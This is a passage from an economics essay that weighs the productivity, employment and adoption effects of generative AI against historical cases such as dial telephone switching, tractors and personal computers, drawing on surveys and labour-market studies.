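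Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate U. If a firm's market value rises by more than its visible investment, they take the difference as a sign of hidden assets, so a share bubble could be mistaken for investment. By their estimate, American total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. This adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth between those dates, too little to explain why growth in output per hour fell by half or more after the computer boom. In 2018, they found that the effects of AI investment were small but growing.

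### What the statistics show for AI

American output per hour rose by 2.7 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 1 to 1.5 percent since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). AI probably had little to do with the increase. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on data up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far. But they expect large and lasting gains eventually.

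Other studies of national data have found little or weak evidence that AI raises productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two uses but no clear link across the economy. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, link AI to higher productivity in their main model, which uses official data by industry, but the result is less robust when they change an assumption about timing.

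Surveys of firms show similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent saw no effect on the number of jobs. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut jobs by 0.7 percent. They therefore expected nearly half of the productivity gain to come from employing fewer people.

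American executives were more hopeful, expecting a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. That is about 0.75 percentage points a year, at most half of what the computer boom added to normal growth. But managers of existing firms may underrate changes from new competitors. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) found that by 1998, after two decades of personal computers, firms that hired their first employee in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of American workers.

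*AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, found larger effects in a survey of American executives. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, but measured gains lagged behind the ones they perceived. They attributed the gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to lower costs. The J-curve could explain the gap, but the executives may also have overrated a tool they had just paid for.

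### Frey's bottleneck

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Frey (2026) expects the gains from AI to stay smaller than those from computers. Computers made it faster to find, store and send information, and the results were reliable because spreadsheets calculate correctly and search engines point to real sources. Language models produce the work itself, and their mistakes can look convincing. Someone accountable for the result must therefore check it, which takes the same expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". If a model saves a lawyer 60 minutes of drafting but checking takes 45 minutes, the net gain is 15 minutes.

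In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing after opposing lawyers found invented citations in it. Frey also cites a study of customer support, where answers are easy to judge and an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent, and a trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Firms that hire fewer juniors because AI can write first drafts may later have too few people who can check those drafts.

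Frey's statistical evidence is weaker. Official output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. That measure rose only 0.2 percent over the year. Such figures vary widely from quarter to quarter, and either a delay or a small effect would produce a low one.

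Some research also supports the view that the gains are merely late. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, and that economies have always taken a long time to absorb such technologies. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) says that the minimal effect on productivity so far was to be expected, because adoption was still fairly low, and that the effect could be quite large this decade.

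The two views partly agree. Frey's remedies are audit trails, standards of due diligence and rules such as a Texas judge's requirement that lawyers certify they have checked AI-drafted text. Firms and courts will need time to make these organisational changes, as manufacturers needed time to redesign their factories. The views differ mainly over how much the work of checking can be reduced. Manufacturers could get rid of the shafts altogether. Checking may not disappear, but it should take less work as models make fewer mistakes and wherever a test can replace a human reader, which is already easier for software than for legal advice. Frey's forecast seems most likely to hold for work in which an error stays hidden for years and someone is held responsible for it.

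### Telling a delay from a small effect

In data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no difference in job creation and losses between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts this if AI is spreading slowly, but they concede that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect.

The best evidence would come from firms that have reorganised around AI. Crocker's factories reported large gains in 1901, when electricity's share of factory power was still well below a quarter and national productivity had barely moved. If the gains from AI are merely delayed, firms that have redesigned their work should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that only bought the software. The comparison has to account for Yotzov and colleagues' finding that more productive firms adopt AI first. If several years of reorganisation bring no clear gain, it becomes hard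 to blame a delay.

Surveys could also measure the investment in retraining and reorganisation that official statistics miss. Suppose AI were adding one percentage point a year to American productivity growth and the statistics showed none of it. By the J-curve formula, the counted share of output would have to shrink by about 1 percent every year. After three years, firms would be putting an extra 3 percent of output into uncounted investment, roughly $800 billion a year in a $27 trillion economy. That seems a lot when most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the statistics are unlikely to be missing a full percentage point of growth for this reason. They could still be missing a few tenths of a point.

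Workers' records of how long they spend drafting and reviewing would help test Frey's argument. If reviewing time does not fall as models improve, Frey is probably right. How widely the gains spread matters too. In the 1920s productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing at once, while Goldman found clear gains in two uses.

A claim of delay also needs a deadline, or no result could count against it. Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how fast American productivity will grow this decade, with Brynjolfsson on the optimistic side. The result will not show whether AI was the cause, because productivity can speed up for other reasons, as it did in 2024. The executives' forecasts are a better test, because they concern the effect of AI and can be checked around the start of 2029. A gain well above 2.25 percent at American firms by then would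 count against Frey. If the gain is smaller and most firms still use AI lightly, the question will remain open.

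## Telephone operators, call-centre agents and young workers

Machines usually take over a job gradually, which makes it hard to trace what became of the people who did it. Automatic telephone switching was an exception, because a town went from human operators to machines in a few minutes, on a date the local newspapers reported. The number of young women working there as operators fell by at least half. Language models have not yet changed any job that abruptly, though call-centre work comes closest.

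### Why AT&T took ninety years

Before dial telephones, a caller asked an operator for a number, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that made the connection without an operator. He allegedly suspected the local operator, who was married to a competitor, of redirecting his calls. A few small telephone companies bought his equipment, but AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones through regional companies, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

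*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to explain the delay. The early machines were no cheaper or better than operators, and AT&T's engineers recommended them only in 1917, when they expected the machines to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. Nearly everything else AT&T did also depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped confused callers. Replacing them required new telephones, directories and accounts, and regulators had to approve new prices. In big cities a telephone number began with the name of an exchange, which callers could not dial until AT&T matched letters to the digits.

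Feigenbaum and Gross turn this into a simple model. A telephone company carries out several activities, such as billing, and each depends on switching. One unit of an activity costs

g = 1 − (α/2)·m − β·s

Here m is the number of tasks (switching and the activity itself) that the company has mechanised, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. Each mechanised task saves α/2. The term s is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 otherwise, and β is the saving when they match.

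Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. With operators and hand-written bills, the cost is 0.85. If the company mechanises switching alone, the cost rises to 0.90 because the billing system still requires an operator's ticket. If it mechanises both, the cost falls to 0.65, but the company must also pay to rebuild every activity. A company can therefore sensibly leave a working machine unused for years. Firms that buy a language model for a support department may face the same problem if the department's refund rules and quality checks were designed for human agents.

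City size explains most of the order in which cities switched to dial after 1919. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have just over a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of operators rises with the number of possible connections, so a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by switching to machines. This probably exaggerates the difference, since most people call only a few others, but AT&T did convert the big cities first. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least one dial exchange, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest.

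Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 38 years, close to the tractor's time. The Depression slowed the conversion to dial in the 1930s, and wartime limits on copper then stopped it. AT&T's regulated monopoly was probably not the main reason for the delay, because state-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

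### The operators and the women who came after them

In 1920 telephone operators were about 2 percent of working women in the United States. AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women, and as many as 40 percent of them left each year, so the job employed many more women over the years than it did at any one time. Roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

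Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared towns that switched to dial at different times. They took the dates from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by the 1940 census. The timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. If young women's employment fell in places like Lawrence but not in places like Lowell, dial switching would be the likely cause. They made this comparison across all the towns, allowing for trends that differed between large and small towns.

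After a town automated its telephone exchange, the number of young operators dropped immediately by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women there disappeared. But the share of these women who were working did not measurably fall; the estimated change was a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the lost operator jobs equalled only 0.66 percent of the group. Even if each loss had left a woman out of work, the fall would have been only just detectable.

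The evidence on where young women worked instead is firmer.

| Change after dial, in percentage points of working women | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typical pay of the group's occupations | −1.9 percent | −0.2 percent |

Women in their early twenties found office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard. Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign of new work, such as taking notes for doctors. They found no clear change in wages, though their data cannot rule out a rise or fall of 10 percent. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did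 fall after automation.

Feigenbaum and Gross also studied women who were already operators. These women are harder to trace because many changed their names when they married, so the study used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to follow about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. It compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose town had automated its telephone exchange were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, about a third below the usual rate. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The operators who still worked were about 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

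These results compare the typical pay of each occupation, so they miss anyone who took a pay cut without changing occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later 51 of them had work, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

The younger women had not yet spent years learning a job that was about to vanish, and they could train as typists instead. They also had advantages that other women lacked, since AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940 and many employers reserved office jobs for white women. Their easy adjustment is therefore weak evidence of how people with fewer options would have done.

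### Call-centre agents

The best-known experiment on language models at work concerns a modern version of the operator's job. For *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Because the company introduced it in stages, the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it.

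Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved. The economists think the model had learned from the best agents' chats and passed their methods on to beginners. New agents were also less likely to quit.

This early result comes from a tool the company introduced in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The tool only advised call-centre agents, but companies now also use language models to answer customers directly.

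If agents work 14 percent faster, the same number of problems takes about 12 percent fewer hours, so employment falls unless customers bring at least 14 percent more problems. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, a trade-news summary of a Fortune article, reports that some economists expect something like this increase. They cite the Jevons paradox, the principle that people may use more of something in total once it takes less to produce. It is named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

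*Where will call center workers go*, a LessWrong post, disagrees. It argues that there is a fixed number of calls to answer, and that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person takes it and pennies when an AI does. It says companies such as AT&T still employed more than 30,000 call-centre workers each because the technology was not yet good enough and customers strongly prefer people. Some firms that had dismissed agents soon rehired them. The post's argument seems closer to the truth than the opposing one for complaints and billing questions, because people don't call their bank more often just because it answers faster. But better service could persuade firms to offer support they did not offer before.

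Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. Contact Center Pipeline's *U.S. Outlook* (2025) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer-service jobs to keep declining over the decade to 2034, while total employment grows by 3.1 percent.

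The Philippines, however, has gained jobs. Outsource Accelerator reports that employment in the country's call-centre sector nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. In November 2026 The Straits Times reported an industry association's estimate that call centres and similar firms there had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. These figures are compatible with Revelio's, because work can move to the Philippines while the world total falls. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. AI that helps an agent in Manila write fluent English could therefore move a job there from Ohio without reducing the total number of agents.

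The worldwide fall of 5.3 percent since late 2023 is much smaller than the immediate loss of at least half the young operators' jobs when a town changed to dial. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the agents who leave take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely discussed evidence beyond call centres comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare how employment changed after late 2022 for workers of different ages and in different occupations. It groups the occupations by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that language models could do or speed up.

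Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. An earlier version of their paper put the fall at 13 percent. Because the fall is relative, if the number of young workers in the less exposed jobs rose from 100 to 105, the number in the exposed jobs went from 100 to about 88. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall.

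The main criticism is that other changes at the time could have reduced the hiring of young programmers. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, interest rates were rising steeply and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers within the same firm in the same month, so a shock that affects the whole firm equally cannot explain the gap. They also get similar results when they exclude technology companies. But these checks don't rule out the possibility that firms had hired too many young people in exposed jobs in particular and then stopped. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, who measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations, found no clear disruption in the wider job market by late 2025 and thought that part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT.

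In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Esposito and Zhang report that the study found no effect on either, and that its estimates are precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2 percent two years after adoption. Both this and the American finding can be true, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked mainly at people who already had jobs, while the American decline is concentrated among beginners. A firm can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay of its existing staff.

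More recent figures mostly support a fall at the entry level. Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio Labs repeated the American design using online career profiles and found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers by August 2026, and 7 percent for workers of all ages in the most exposed jobs. Job advertisements in those occupations were 29 percent below those in the least exposed. Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia studied nearly all American job advertisements up to March 2025 and found that those for routine jobs fell by 13 percent after ChatGPT's release, while those for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20 percent. Fewer advertisements do not always mean fewer jobs, since firms also hire through referrals and contractors.

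Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, reviewed the research available by about June 2026 and called the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but think most of the change is still to come. That seems a fair summary. A large fall in employment among people in their early twenties in exposed jobs is compatible with a small overall effect, because they are a small part of the workforce.

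The fall among beginners is somewhat surprising, since beginners gained the most from the assistant in the call-centre experiment. One possible explanation is that an assistant that makes a beginner nearly as good as an expert also lets a firm do the same work with fewer beginners. Another is that a model can now often do, without help, the tasks firms used to give beginners, such as first drafts and simple queries.

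### Job losses that appear before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang argue that early statistics are bound to look worse than the eventual outcome. Both work at micro1, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The company earns money by recruiting people to help train AI models, so it has an interest in the claim that AI creates jobs, but this doesn't make their evidence wrong.

An existing firm can use AI to cut hours immediately, because it already has customers and a product. A new firm must first develop something, test it and find buyers, and its founder's unpaid hours never appear in payroll statistics. Suppose a support company answers 1,000 queries a week at 6 minutes each, which takes 100 hours. If AI cuts the time to 4 minutes, the company needs only about 67 hours, and the loss of 33 hours appears in the statistics within months. To make up for it, the company would have to answer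 1,500 queries a week, or new firms would have to hire people for 33 hours of other work. Either could take years.

Esposito and Zhang look for this sequence in the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while older firms lost about a million a year overall. But a firm in its first year can only add jobs, so the split would look similar in any decade. Their comparison between industries is more informative. By 1982, industries whose workers were more exposed to automation had lost clearly more jobs at firms founded before 1977. By 1998, newer firms in those industries seemed to have made up much of the loss, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate. The evidence is therefore stronger for the initial losses than for new jobs replacing them.

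Esposito and Zhang also simulated the effect of AI with a model of the economy. If AI suddenly became 50 percent more efficient, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent and recover after about three years. If the same gain spread over seven years, paid hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent, too little to show up in national statistics. Payrolls so far are consistent with the slower path, but Esposito and Zhang concede that they are equally consistent with AI having no effect. The results depend on the assumed 50 percent gain, and AI has been improving much faster than that. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models about three times as efficient every year.

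Esposito and Zhang cite two studies from 2026, which found that 10 to 20 percent more firms had started in industries where AI can do more of the work of starting a firm. However, the new firms tend to be small and have not yet visibly affected payrolls.

### How far the telephone pattern fits

In the telephone industry, newcomers found other work and experienced operators lost out. Language models seem to be doing the opposite, with young people's jobs disappearing while older workers keep theirs, but this evidence tracks jobs by age, not whether people find other work. Telephone companies also stopped hiring beginners. Young, white, American-born women made up 68.5 percent of the industry's operators in 1920 and only 27.8 percent in 1940. Tracking operators' jobs by age in the 1930s would have shown a fall much like the one in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, but it would not have shown that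 most young women were still working, often as secretaries or waitresses.

Payroll data by occupation can show that beginners are missing from exposed jobs but not where they went, so the evidence so far does not show whether newcomers have adapted.

There is little evidence so far for the second half of the pattern, losses for experienced workers. Existing workers in Denmark lost neither pay nor hours, and older Americans in exposed occupations kept their jobs. This may be because the dial took over local calls completely, while most experienced office workers still do tasks that firms do not hand to a model. Those workers could face losses later if models take over more of their work.

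Today's beginners may also have fewer other jobs to move into. Telephone operating made up about 2 percent of young women's jobs, and the nearest growing occupation was office typing. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 percent of American workers, and office work is among the most affected. If the nearest alternatives are shrinking too, more young people may end up like the teenagers of the 1930s, who found lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a warning to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that white-collar workers may face a "China shock", a reference to the factory towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 and took many years to recover.

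How well displaced workers adapt also depends on the wider economy. In the 1930s, young women adapted less well where demand had collapsed, much as displaced farm tenants found little work until the war. Testing whether the telephone pattern fits language models would take data on people rather than occupations, like the data Feigenbaum and Gross collected. The pattern fits if the employment rate and pay of all young people hold up in places where employers adopted language models early, and it does not fit if both fall there.

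## How fast people and firms have taken up language models

The tractor spread slowly compared with other inventions. Its 10–90 lag was between 32 and 43 years, depending on the measure. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Jovanovic and Lach, who found a lag of about 15 years for a group of 21 innovations, and Grübler, who found lags of 15 to 30 years for most of the 265 he collected.

Other economists measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that countries took up 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the lag for 25 technologies. Few countries recorded their first tractor, so Comin and Mestieri estimated arrival dates from later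 data. The use of a technology usually grows fast at first and then more slowly, so if growth is slowing more sharply in one of two similar countries, that country probably started later.

| Technology and year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning yarn, 1779 | 130 |
| Passenger railways, 1825 | 73 |
| Telephone, 1876 | 49 |
| Cars, 1885 | 36 |
| Tractor, 1892 | 57 |
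| Personal computer, 1973 | 14 |
| Internet, 1983 | 6 |

Part of this fall comes from the method, since a technology invented in 1983 could not show a 50-year lag in a study published in 2017. But the lag also halved between railways and cars, which are both old enough to avoid that problem.

The time a new technology needed to reach 70 percent of American households also fell, from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. If that trend continued, a technology launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and 13 to reach 70 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years of its launch. The trend is based only on technologies that eventually reached 70 percent, so it leaves out those that stalled.

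### Americans who use generative AI

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. In 1984 a US government survey began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming used its wording to ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in an online survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 in each round. They asked separately about use outside work, and weighted the answers to match official figures for age, education and occupation.

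People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, so Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by post, including some without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29 percent in the online survey. The match is slightly less reassuring because Pew asked at least six months earlier, when fewer people had tried ChatGPT.

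The share of working-age Americans who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). In May 2026, 55 percent used it outside work and 45 percent of workers used it for their job.

Growth in the use of generative AI has slowed. About 45 percent of working-age adults were using it 21 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the share rose by 17 points over the next 21 months.

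Personal computers spread more slowly at first. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. The gap was much wider outside work, where 5 percent used a computer in 1984 and 34 percent used generative AI in 2024. Bick and colleagues first concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in 2026, raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39 to 45 percent and concludes that generative AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

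Early users of computers and generative AI were similar in education and age. Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use a computer in 1984 and generative AI in 2024, and people over 50 were the least likely to use either. But more women than men used computers at work in 1984, because so many women were secretaries, while more men than women used generative AI in 2024.

### The choice of starting date

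These comparisons count from each technology's first mass-market product, but the choice of product is debatable. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. Language models also existed before ChatGPT. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

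The table applies the same rule for choosing a start date to every technology. It counts the internet from 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic, which leaves out a long research phase. Counting generative AI from GPT-2 would include its research phase, since GPT-2 was a research model that hardly anyone outside the field used. On that count, generative AI would have taken a little over seven years to reach 62 percent of working-age Americans, about as fast as the internet, which took seven years to reach 60 percent.

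| Technology and level of use | Years since first mass-market product | Years since invention |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 62 percent of working-age adults (2026) | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 9 (transformer, 2017) |
| Internet, 60 percent of people (2002) | 7 (1995) | 19 (1983) |
| Personal computer, 70 percent of working-age adults (2003) | 22 (IBM PC, 1981) | 30 (1973) |
| Tractor, 60 percent of farms (1954) | 37 (Fordson, 1917) | 62 (1892) |

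Generative AI has spread fastest by either rule. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. It rejects starting dates before about 2020 because earlier language models were much less useful, and notes that starting from GPT-3 would add only about two years.

The 10–90 lag avoids the problem because it ignores everything before 10 percent. Between August 2024 and May 2026, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of people using generative AI, rose by 0.70 in 1.75 years. The slope b is about 0.4, and the formula 4.39 / b gives a lag of 11 years. But a logistic curve with that slope would have passed 10 percent in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so early growth must have been much steeper. If use actually passed 10 percent in mid-2023 and keeps to the recent slope from now on, it will reach 90 percent around 2030, a lag of about seven years. If use levels off at 80 percent of adults, the lag is a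 little under five years.

Both results are far below the usual 15 to 30 years, but they measure only whether people use the technology at all. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. A logistic curve would also be a poor guide to how much of their work people will eventually do with AI.

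### Firms

The longest series on firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which every two weeks asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18 percent. In manufacturing, the new wording more than doubled the measured rate, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note.

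On the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The old and new series both give a slope b of about 0.5. If every firm eventually adopts AI, the 10–90 lag would be about nine years, roughly a fifth of the tractor's on the same assumption. But the new series covers less than a year, and early data show little about where adoption will level off.

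Some executives think AI adoption among their firms is close to its limit. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) summarises a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to start using AI within three years. In most of the countries, including the United States, executives expected fewer firms to be using generative AI by then. Most of the surveyed firms already use AI, so adoption has less room to grow among them than among American businesses as a whole.

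Large firms are ahead in using AI, as large farms were with tractors. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census figures published in October 2026, which show that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. But Allen found that the very smallest firms used it more than their size would suggest.

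### Why the surveys disagree

Three respectable surveys gave different figures for American adoption of AI in late 2025 because, Allen explains, they counted different things. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI. Bick and colleagues found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys executives, estimated that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

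All three figures could describe the same economy. Suppose 95 firms have 4 employees each and 5 firms have 200 each, for a total of 1,380 workers. If all 5 large firms and 13 of the small ones use AI, then 18 percent of firms use it, and those firms employ 1,052 people, or 76 percent of workers. If 54 percent of those people use AI themselves, 41 percent of all workers do. American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Fewer than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 percent of workers.

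Estimates also depend on the period a survey asks about. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, while Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at least that often, and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). The trend is not entirely certain either, since one of the three surveys of use at work listed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab recently found a fall.

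Some survey answers are also unreliable. About a tenth of Census respondents do not know whether their firm uses AI, and in the early years some employees used it without telling their managers. Allen suspects that executives now feel pressure to say their firm uses AI, which would raise estimates from surveys like the Atlanta one.

Records of real conversations have a different weakness, because a classifier has the text of a chat but usually no information about the user's job, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* A lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper therefore both count as editors. OpenAI's researchers classed more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written documents, although only 2.4 percent of American workers are in occupations that officially include that task.

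### Widespread but shallow use

Bick and colleagues also looked at what people use generative AI for. They asked workers their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks for it in a government database, and asked which tasks they performed and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. Four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 covered about 14,000 workers.

They describe current use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI. Use passed 70 percent in only about one occupation in six, and in no single task. The highest rate for a task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Among occupations, use ranged from 87 percent of computer scientists in research to 5 percent of animal caretakers. In many occupations, a substantial minority used it while most of their colleagues,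 who did very similar work, did not.

People who use generative AI do not spend much time with it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90 percent of users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Among people who use it for work, average weekly hours of use have stayed flat since November 2024. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives average 1.5 hours a week with AI. In the published version of their study, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that workers used generative AI during 1 to 7 percent of American work hours in late 2024, although 27 percent of workers had used it in the previous week.

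Early tractor adoption followed the opposite pattern. Few farms had a tractor in 1920, but those that did immediately got a large part of their pulling power from it.

### Comparing like with like

Trying a chatbot takes about as much commitment as hiring a neighbour's tractor for a day did. No census counted the farmers who hired tractors, but they must have far outnumbered tractor owners, because so many owners hired theirs out.

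The Census Bureau's count of firms is more comparable to the tractor ownership figures, since it counts businesses whatever their size, as the farm census did. About a quarter of American firms used AI in late 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Tractor ownership reached the same level in about 1941, 24 years after the Fordson's. But a farmer had to buy a machine to count as an owner, while a firm can count as a user if one employee asked a chatbot for help with an email.

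Daily use is a stricter measure of adoption. Gallup puts it at 16 percent of employees, about the share of farms that had a tractor in 1933, 16 years after the Fordson came out. By this measure, language models have spread about four times as fast as tractors did.

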